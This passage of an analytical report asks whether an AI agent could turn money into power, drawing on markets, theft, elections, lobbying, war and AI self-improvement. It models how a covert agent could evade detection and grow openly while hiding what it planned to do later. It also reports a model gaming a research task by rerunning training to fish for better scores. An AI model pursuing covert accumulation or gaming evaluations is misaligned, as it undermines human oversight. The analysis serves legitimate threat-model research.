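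Jane Street denies manipulation and says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, profiting from price differences between related assets, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'*. The losses on shares and futures fit either account, because an arbitrageur also expects to lose on one side of a trade when it gains on the other. In its appeal, the firm argues that an earlier report by SEBI's own surveillance department couldn't establish that its trading had moved prices in its favour for over 90% of the periods examined. Its lawyer told the tribunal in October 2026 that the bank shares had risen when Jane Street was selling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026).

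SEBI ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees, then about $570 million, which it considered unlawful gains, and barred Jane Street from the market. This was about 13% of the $4.3 billion the firm had made in India over the period (Vishnoi, Hu and Chakraborty, 2025, *Jane Street curbed in India after $4.3 billion trading gain*). SEBI lifted the bar after the firm deposited the money in an escrow account, but by October 2026 Jane Street had not resumed trading in India. On 21 October, the tribunal hearing its appeal postponed a decision on whether SEBI must hand over more trading records (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). SEBI says its investigation is continuing, and the tribunal has not decided whether there was any manipulation.

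Jane Street's size in India made it easier to notice. Its $1 billion profit was large enough to make news, and SEBI used the firm's profits to choose which days to examine, though it wrote in its order that profits alone don't indicate anything illegal. According to Jane Street's appeal, SEBI also set up a special team after a rival, a hedge fund manager, complained about unusual price movements in the market. The investigation then made further scrutiny more likely. SEBI told the exchanges to watch the firm's future positions closely, according to a National Stock Exchange of India circular, and Tiwari reports that tax authorities have also scrutinised its Indian trades.

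But losing access to India didn't stop Jane Street from growing. India provided more than 10% of the firm's trading revenue in 2024 and only 3% in the first half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s India Revenue Shrank Before SEBI Trading Ban* (2025). That fall came before the ban, and competition and new restrictions on options trading may explain some of it. The firm's worldwide trading revenue almost doubled in 2025, from $20.5 billion in 2024. An agent with many sources of income can survive exposure in one of them, as long as the authorities elsewhere don't also act.

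### Stolen money that is hard to spend

Theft seems to avoid many of the frictions in this report, since a thief needs no customers and doesn't push up the price of what it takes. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest known theft of its kind. The FBI soon blamed North Korea, according to Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025).

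The thieves took the money much faster than they could turn it into something useful. Transactions in most cryptocurrencies are public, so investigators could follow the stolen coins. Fortune (2025) reported that days after the theft, much of the money was still unused, and a fall in the cryptocurrency's price had reduced the value of the stolen coins to about $1 billion. German and Swiss authorities later shut down services that they believed criminals had used to launder such funds. In August 2026, Bybit won a US court order to freeze stolen assets that investigators had identified.

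A thief's balance can therefore be far larger than the amount they can spend, much as the paper value of Amaranth's positions was higher than the price it could sell them for. This would be a serious problem for an agent that needed to buy chips or electricity from ordinary companies, which may refuse stolen money or have to return it. The agent might also have to wait to spend the money, which would slow the compounding of its gains.

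Even so, very little of the money stolen from Bybit was recovered. Bybit (2026) puts the amount recovered at about $48 million and the amount frozen at about $31 million, together roughly 5% of what the thieves took. Public figures don't show how much of the other 95% North Korea has been able to spend. Being identified didn't end the thefts either. Groups linked to North Korea stole a record $2 billion in 2025 and have taken more than $6 billion in total, according to analysis by the blockchain research firm Elliptic in Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing* (2026).

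A state with its own territory and army protects these thieves. An AI agent without such a protector would be easier to stop once people had identified it, because its computers would be where a government or their owner could switch them off.

### Covert and lawful growth

Detection limits covert growth far more than lawful growth. North Korea's hackers are known to have stolen $6 billion over many years, while Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. A lawful business can advertise, borrow from banks and sue people who take its property. Vanguard and BlackRock grew to their current size while publishing their shareholdings.

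Suppose a covert agent grows by 50% a year but has a 15% chance each year of being caught and losing everything. After twenty years, only 4% of such agents would have escaped, and each of those would be about 3,300 times its original size. Counting those caught as zero, the average agent would be about 129 times its original size. A lawful agent could reach that average without the risk by growing at 27.5% a year.

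The risk of detection is a weaker safeguard if many agents try to accumulate power. If 100 agents each had an independent 4% chance of escaping detection for twenty years, the chance that at least one would succeed is 98%. Their chances probably wouldn't be independent, however, because discovering the first agent would make people more alert to the others.

Large lawful actors still face antitrust cases, and others may form coalitions against them. But opponents need a reason to act, and an agent could grow lawfully and openly while hiding only what it planned to do later. Disclosure rules would then reveal its size without giving anyone grounds to stop it.

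It isn't clear whether better AI would make covert growth easier or harder. In *Detecting Cartels for Ex Officio Investigations* (2024), the OECD expects AI to give competition authorities more opportunities to find cartels. But companies can mislead authorities by imitating competition. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) examined a cartel of road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino and found that a detection method based on companies' costs may not be enough to reveal such a cartel.

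According to the OECD's *Competition enforcement*, authorities have traditionally relied most on leniency programmes, which reward cartel members who confess. The trading algorithms that learned to collude in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations never made an agreement, so they would have had nothing to confess. But investigators can re-examine old records with better tools, so they could still discover a covert act years after it first escaped notice.

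## Can wealth be turned into political power or force?

Some assets come with power, such as the shares held by index funds, which carry votes. But a rich agent usually has to convert its money into power, and that conversion has its own returns to scale. If power rises with the square root of wealth, for example, an agent needs a hundred times as much money to get ten times the power. If its wealth grows by 50% a year, its power grows by only 22%.

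### What campaign money buys

Candidates who spend more usually win, but popular candidates also find it easier to raise money. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, separated the effect of spending from the effect of popularity. He studied elections for the US House of Representatives in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once. Because the candidates and the district stayed the same, he could compare changes in the vote with changes in spending. He found that spending had an "extremely small impact" on the vote. His estimates for challengers were about a tenth of earlier ones.

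An extra $100,000 added about 0.33 percentage points to a candidate's vote share, according to Econlib (2014). On the radio programme Freakonomics, Levitt said that doubling a candidate's spending added only about one point. If that held at every scale, a candidate spending $1 million would need $32 million to gain five points and about $1 billion to gain ten. Even an agent whose campaign budget grew by 50% a year would gain only about 0.6 points each year.

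No election has tested the rule over such a range, and rematches are unusual. A challenger may also raise more money the second time because the race is closer, which would distort the comparison. The political scientist Alan Gerber used a different method in *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes* (1998) and found that spending by sitting senators does help them win elections.

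Returns to campaign spending may increase when spending is low. About half of the more than 5,000 challengers for House seats between 1972 and 2006 spent less than $100,000, and only one of those won, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009), an advocacy group. Some of them probably raised so little because they had no chance of winning. At the top end of spending, *The price of a vote* (2017) found that the leading candidates in Brazilian elections spent more per vote than poorer ones.

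Field experiments measure persuasion more directly. A campaign contacts randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it did not contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such experiments with nine of their own. Their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate was one in 175. Earlier contact sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had faded by election day in the few experiments that checked.

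Diminishing returns don't explain this result. Most voters in the canvassing experiments had received no other visit of this kind, yet the visit had almost no effect. In the growth equation, *c* is close to zero, so *a* hardly matters. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day most voters have heard the arguments and fall back on party loyalty. Campaigns on ballot measures, which carry no party labels, won over about 3% of the voters they contacted. The average effect in primaries was 4.5%, but the margin of error included zero.

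A tiny effect can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a campaign wins over one in every 800 voters it contacts, it would have to contact about 430,000 people to win that many votes. The experiments also leave out other things money can buy, such as higher turnout among a candidate's existing supporters.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

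In the November 2026 elections for Congress, AI companies and investors tried to influence who would regulate them. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

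Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The side that spent less won the race, but the nomination didn't go to an opponent of regulation.

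After that, the groups mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18.

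Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI didn't decide most people's votes, but that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. He says that South Carolina was the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, and that pro-safety groups "won big". Sataua reports more mixed results. Leading the Future also backed a Democrat who won in Florida and a Republican who lost in Montana. Public First spent more than $850,000 on the Republican who lost the Florida race.

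The cryptocurrency industry spent more and did little better. Its main network, Fairshake, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to help the Republican Ken Paxton win a Senate seat in Texas, and that Paxton lost by about ten points. Paxton's opponent made a popular advertisement about Musk's spending.

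These defeats are weaker evidence than the experiments. Most of the money spent on losing candidates went to Republicans in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, and nobody knows how those candidates would have done without it. The money may have won them some votes, but not enough. The results do show that opponents can use a large donation against the candidate it was meant to help, and this harm grows with the size of the donation.

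Gioino mentions that wealthy donors may have had one success, since a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the morning after the election. That would fit Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns can sway ballot measures. But voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, so an industry can lose even when the ballot has no party labels.

### Can AI make persuasion cheaper?

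*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that conversations with a chatbot could win votes for $48 to $74 each, compared with about $100 for video advertising. The estimate assumes the conversations work as well in a campaign as in a survey. Voters would also have to agree to talk to the chatbot, and Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that much of the effect might fade before election day.

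Secrecy seems to make persuasion weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI with covert instructions tried to shift participants' views on universal basic income. After eight weeks, it had shifted those views by 0.034 standard deviations, about as much as a campaign advertisement shifts opinions of a candidate. A single open conversation had about ten times the effect. Open persuasion can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, though signing a petition is a much smaller step than switching parties.

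A bigger model isn't necessarily much more persuasive, either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had larger effects than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to each person. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, which could give opponents something to attack.

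### Lobbying and threats

If money could buy policy cheaply, companies would spend far more on politics than they do. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder raised this puzzle in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on national elections in 1999 and 2000, while the federal government spent nearly $2 trillion a year. They found little evidence that donations change how legislators vote, and concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to charity.

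American companies spend several times as much on lobbying as their political committees give to candidates, which suggests that they expect lobbying to pay better. The best-known estimate of the return comes from a 2009 study by Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, which examined a 2004 tax break for profits earned abroad. Companies that had lobbied for it saved about $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. But this is an average return, and it attributes the whole tax break to lobbying. Karam Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated how much lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was very small, but the policies were worth so much to the companies that the average return was still more than 130%.

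Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010) that businesses tend to win when voters aren't paying attention. Few people have an opinion about the tax treatment of foreign profits, but many have one about a data centre next door. An agent could therefore earn high returns from lobbying on many obscure issues, but much lower returns on those that would give it control over other people. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success, partly because wealthy interests often opposed one another.

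Power also includes keeping a question from coming to a decision, as Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). A company that stops a bill in committee doesn't have to persuade any voters. A campaign fund can have the same effect without being spent. If $100 million is enough to defeat a few members of Congress, it may frighten hundreds of them, since none knows who the targets will be. White attributes much of the crypto groups' influence to this kind of fear. But such a threat can also stop working on everyone at once, as Hashim expects after the midterms. Donors may lose faith too. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

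### When force has increasing returns

Armed force can have quite different returns. Economists describe conflicts with a contest success function, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to analyse competition for political favours and Jack Hirshleifer later applied to war:

`p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)`

Here *x* and *y* are the resources the two sides commit, and *p* is the first side's chance of winning. The exponent *m* sets how much an advantage in resources affects that chance.

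| First side's resources relative to its rival's | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One and a half times | 55% | 60% | 77% |
| Twice | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| Ten times | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

When *m* is 1 or less, each additional unit of resources adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. When *m* is 3, returns increase until a side has about 79% of its rival's strength, then diminish. Going from half the rival's strength to equality adds 39 percentage points to the chance of winning, while going from 1.5 times the rival's strength to twice adds only 12. Increasing returns therefore mostly benefit a weaker side that is catching up.

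The ability to concentrate force makes *m* large. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester showed that if every gun can fire at any enemy, an army's strength grows with the square of its numbers. An army of 200 would destroy an equally skilled army of 100 and have about 173 soldiers left. In a narrow mountain pass, where soldiers can fight only one at a time, it would have about 100 left. *m* is also larger when luck plays little part and the loser can't retreat, hide or rebuild. Fortifications and guerrilla tactics make it smaller, as do nuclear weapons on hidden submarines, which let a much weaker country threaten unbearable damage.

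Real wars suggest that *m* is often small. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covered conflicts since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other, even after he halved its strength to allow for its commitments elsewhere. The stronger side won only about 70%, which implies an *m* of roughly 0.5. This estimate probably understates the value of strength, because countries that expect to lose often give in without fighting. The stronger side also tends to have less at stake, so it may commit only a fraction of its strength.

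### Why rivals combine, and why they sometimes don't

A conqueror can add its victims' resources to its own, as the East India Company did with Bengal's taxes. Suppose an agent is twice as strong as each of ten rivals, loses nothing in battle and takes over everything that belonged to those it defeats. Its chances depend on whether it meets them separately or together:

| *m* | Chance of beating all ten, one at a time | Chance of beating all ten together |
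|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 31% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 83% | 0.8% |

When *m* is 3, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the rivals cooperate, because increasing returns to force help whichever side is larger, and a coalition of ten is five times as strong as the agent. When *m* is 0.5, the agent is more likely to win one battle against the whole coalition than ten in a row against separate rivals.

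According to balance-of-power theory, the strongest state's rivals will usually cooperate against it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states tend to join the weaker side because the strongest state is the one that threatens them. European powers formed one coalition after another against Napoleon and defeated him in 1814 and again in 1815.

But Europe may be unusual. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth, Richard Little, Stuart Kaufman and colleagues studied eight other international systems spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. In ancient China, the state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The rivals had earlier formed alliances against Qin, but Qin broke these up with bribes and separate deals. Qi, the last to fall, had stood aside while Qin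 defeated the others.

Coalitions fail partly because resistance is expensive and protects even the states that stay out, so each state would prefer others to do the fighting. States may also disagree about which countries are dangerous. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that they respond to threats more than to power alone, and judge a threat partly by how close a country is and what it seems to intend. Jack Levy and William Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) found that European states often combined against the strongest land power but seldom against the strongest naval power, whose ships and trade endangered their territory less. An agent that grew through trade might therefore provoke less resistance than one that built an army, at least until others thought it could use its wealth against them.

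### A billionaire against the Russian state

Wealth that depends on another actor's laws can disappear when that actor becomes an enemy. Mikhail Khodorkovsky gained control of the Russian oil company Yukos in the mid-1990s, when the government was short of money and sold large companies cheaply to a few bankers. In 1996 he and other businessmen helped finance President Boris Yeltsin's re-election. Money bought a great deal of influence then because the government was weak and needed the businessmen's help.

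By 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest person in Russia, with a fortune of around $15 billion. He funded opposition parties and challenged President Vladimir Putin about corruption at a televised meeting. That October, armed officers arrested him on his plane at a Siberian airport. The government claimed billions of dollars in unpaid taxes from his oil company, Yukos, and auctioned its main oil-producing subsidiary to an unknown firm, which the state-owned Rosneft bought within days. A court convicted Khodorkovsky of fraud and tax evasion, and he spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him in 2013.

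Khodorkovsky could pay for lawyers, politicians and publicity, but his fortune was mostly shares in a company whose oil fields, bank accounts and staff were within reach of the Russian police. Foreign law gave the owners little protection. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, and Russia refused.

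## Could a more capable agent get around these limits?

The traders, monopolists and billionaires who ran into these limits had only human abilities. A more capable AI agent might make better predictions, enter more markets at once, sell things that nobody else can make, or improve its own software. Each of these abilities would weaken some frictions but has its own limits.

### Better predictions

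Under the square-root law, doubling a trader's edge can multiply its highest possible profit by eight, and a more skilful trader can put far more money to use. But an edge can't be larger than the price movements it predicts. If gains and losses are equally large, a trader that is right 60% of the time earns a fifth as much per dollar before costs as one that is always right. After costs, it earns less than a hundredth as much if both trade the amount that is most profitable for them. Improving from 60% to 90% multiplies the profit by 64, but improving from 90% to 100% only roughly doubles it. No trader can always be right, because some prices depend on events that no available data could predict.

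Other businesses have similar ceilings. For example, the single vending machine in Andon Labs' test could make only a limited number of sales. Skill helps most where current performance is far below what is possible.

### More markets

An agent that has reached its capacity in one market can enter another. The trader who could use $100 million in one market and earn $5 million a year could use $1 billion across ten unrelated markets of the same kind and earn $50 million a year. If it could always find another market as good as the last, it would have constant returns and could grow exponentially, even though returns diminish steeply within each market.

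Copying is especially useful here because an AI could assign a copy of itself to every market, including those too small to justify a human specialist's salary.

But an agent will normally enter the best markets first. Suppose its edge is 10% in the first market, 9% in the second, and so on down to 1% in the tenth. It would earn about $19 million a year from all ten, less than four times what it would earn from the first alone.

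Markets that look separate may also rise and fall together. The formula for the effective size of a team of AI agents also applies to investments. If every pair of markets has a correlation of 0.3, ten markets spread risk only as well as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand only as well as 3.3. The agent still expects ten times the profit from ten markets, but it can lose money in several at once, as Jane Street did in July 2026. If the markets are so closely linked that they share the same mispricing, expected profit no longer grows in proportion to the number of markets, because buying in one moves prices in the others.

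An agent that kept expanding into new markets would eventually run out of them. It could then grow only by taking business from rivals or by growing along with the world economy.

### New products

Trading profits above the market return come at other traders' expense, but a company that invents a useful product also benefits its customers. Demand for each product is limited, as Standard Oil found with kerosene, but there is no obvious limit to the number of useful products. People also have less reason to resist an agent that benefits them than one that takes their money.

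AI companies show how fast this kind of growth can be. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. This can happen even if neither company's own growth rate rises, so faster growth in a bigger industry isn't necessarily evidence of increasing returns. Tenfold growth also can't last long, because a company that started with $10 billion of revenue would pass the world's annual output of $117 trillion in just over four years.

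Inventors also keep only a small part of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that they capture about 2% of it, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. If all the world's growth came from one agent's inventions and the agent kept 2% of the gains, its share of the world's resources would level off at 2%.

However, that calculation treats every benefit as wealth, and much of the benefit of an invention is enjoyment or saved time, which nobody could use against the agent. An agent could also keep more of the gains by using an invention itself instead of selling it, as an AI company would if it reserved its best model for its own research.

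### Software that improves itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all the research that improves AI software while the number of computers stayed the same. Computers that can train a leading model can run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the number of researchers would jump. Forethought guesses that software efficiency, which had been doubling about every six months, might then double every month or two. Whether progress would keep speeding up after that depends on how quickly new improvements became harder to find.

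Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then speeds up, and if the pattern continues, the model predicts infinite progress eight months after the start.

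Forethought's measure *r* is the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A new method counts as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would. When *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many researchers, so progress is exponential. When *r* is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. In terms of the growth equation,

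`a = 2 − 1/r`

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Equivalent *a* | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 19% longer | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% shorter | 5 months |
| 2.4 | 1.58 | 33% shorter | 3 months |

The best estimate that Forethought cites comes from the research group Epoch AI, which compared progress in computer vision with the number of researchers in the field. Its median for *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models as for computer vision. These figures make acceleration plausible,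 but the range for computer vision includes both a slowdown and an explosion. The figures also measure only improvements in training efficiency, while the argument depends partly on how efficiently models run.

### Experiments need computers

The main objection is that AI researchers would have to share a fixed amount of computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that makes this precise:

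`software progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45`

If computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of equally good researchers speeds up research by only 46%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. With the median estimate of 1.4, *a* falls from 1.29 to 0.84, and each doubling takes 12% longer than the last. The estimate of 1.4 may also be too high here, because it is based on years when computing power was growing too, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better-equipped experiments.

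Forethought replies that better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. If the computing power needed for experiments fell as quickly as that needed to run the AI researchers, the threshold for acceleration would go back to an *r* of 1. This reply is more convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models than for ideas that work only at the largest scale. Forethought similarly argues that more efficient methods could shorten training, in response to the objection that each new model takes months to train.

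### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

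METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding on bottlenecks and diminishing returns.

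Even if the finding is right, it implies steep diminishing returns to research labour. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times by now, because they find the easier ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. A tenfold gain in labour therefore produces only about a twofold gain in progress. Cotra still considers this alarming, because AI can go on multiplying labour much faster than hiring could.

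Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. As AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Under the formula above, doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. After allowing for added computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. If he is right, self-improvement depends heavily on buying more computers.

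Tests of whether AI can do research without people have had less impressive results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The models hadn't seen the published method, and each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that probably knew the published method did better but still didn't match it.

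Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report more mixed progress in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*. The tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, have been doubling in length about every 3.6 months, but progress was weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

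These results are compatible with a doubling of progress at Anthropic, where people still choose what to work on and check the results. But Forethought's model assumes that AI does all of the research. Until it does, the steps that people still do limit the speed of the whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. Epoch AI's experiment concerned only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI will take over those steps.

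### Chips and electricity

An agent that needs more computers has to buy chips, memory and electricity from suppliers who can't expand quickly. A rush of orders therefore raises prices, much as a large order for shares does.

Memory chips are an example. Supply agreements and AI orders now tie up about half of the available capacity for the main kinds of memory, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The article reports that the market research firm IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, or about 50% in two years. Memory is only part of the cost of a phone, so its own price has probably risen much more. Buyers have already reacted, and smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, which IDC blames on memory costs (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High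 of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

High memory prices, unlike high share prices, encourage manufacturers to make more. But new factories take years to build, and IDC expects no relief until the second half of 2028.

This friction doesn't necessarily protect small actors against large ones. Gangwar reports that new memory capacity will probably go to AI and server companies first. IDC expects shipments of Android phones, which include most cheap models, to fall by 15.8% in 2027, compared with 2.8% for iPhones. The buyers who can pay least drop out first, so a rich agent might keep growing while the memory shortage holds back its poorer rivals.

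Electricity is also scarce in the places where companies want to build. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. They used about 485 in 2025, so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. The agency says grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

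A single agent could grow much faster than 16% a year by outbidding other users. An agent with 1% of the world's data centres could grow a hundredfold before it had them all. After that, its growth would depend on new power stations and grid connections. Greater capability would help most in improving chips and algorithms, which would let the agent do more with the same electricity.

### How long a lead lasts

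An agent that improves quickly gains little advantage if others catch up just as quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that cheap "meek" models will eventually come close to the best ones (summarised in a research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026). They compare a developer whose spending on training grows 3.6-fold a year with one that spends $1,000 each time it trains a model. Both benefit from better algorithms, which double the effective computing power of a given budget about every eight months, and from better hardware, which doubles it about every two years.

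The measure of quality is training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. More computing power reduces the loss, but by less and less. Suppose each doubling of effective computing power removes a tenth of the loss that more training could still eliminate.

| Years | Leader's spending compared with its rival's | Rival's avoidable error | Leader's avoidable error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
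| 0 | the same | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 81 | 67 | 14 |
| 4 | 168 times | 43 | 20 | 23 |
| 10 | 366,000 times | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 134 billion times | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The gap widens for about four years and then closes, however much more the leader spends. The leader couldn't sustain this spending for twenty years anyway, because it would reach $134 trillion a year, more than the world produces.

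But a small gap in error can still lead to a large gap in power. After ten years, the rival in the table still makes seven times as many avoidable errors as the leader, which could be decisive in a direct contest. The MIT brief concedes that small differences can matter a great deal in competitive games, where players with growing computing power may keep pulling ahead until they approach perfect play. A leader with a hundred times as many computers could also run a hundred times as many copies of an equally good model.

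The argument also assumes that everyone trains on the same kind of data and benefits equally from new algorithms. The brief acknowledges that models might go beyond imitating people if they learned from data that AI had generated or selected. The assumption about algorithms looks even weaker if a company automates its research and keeps the discoveries secret. The researchers cite the similar running costs of commercial models as evidence that convergence has begun, but the brief describes these data as sparse.

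Falling prices are evidence that rivals can catch up. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, within 18 months, 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, a rival with a hundredth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's current performance in under two years. That would be fast enough to keep rivals close if progress stayed steady, but far too slow if the leader's software were improving a thousandfold in five months, as in Forethought's model when *r* is 1.4.

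### Which frictions capability reduces

Greater capability helps most against frictions caused by poor decisions or poor communication, and less against those caused by physical shortages or other people's choices.

| Friction | Does greater capability reduce it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Market impact | Partly. A larger edge justifies larger orders, but they still move prices. | Sato and Kanazawa found no sign of a type of trader that escapes the square-root law. |
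| Illiquidity | Partly. A careful agent can avoid debt and sell slowly. | Amaranth and Archegos had borrowed heavily and couldn't choose when to sell. |
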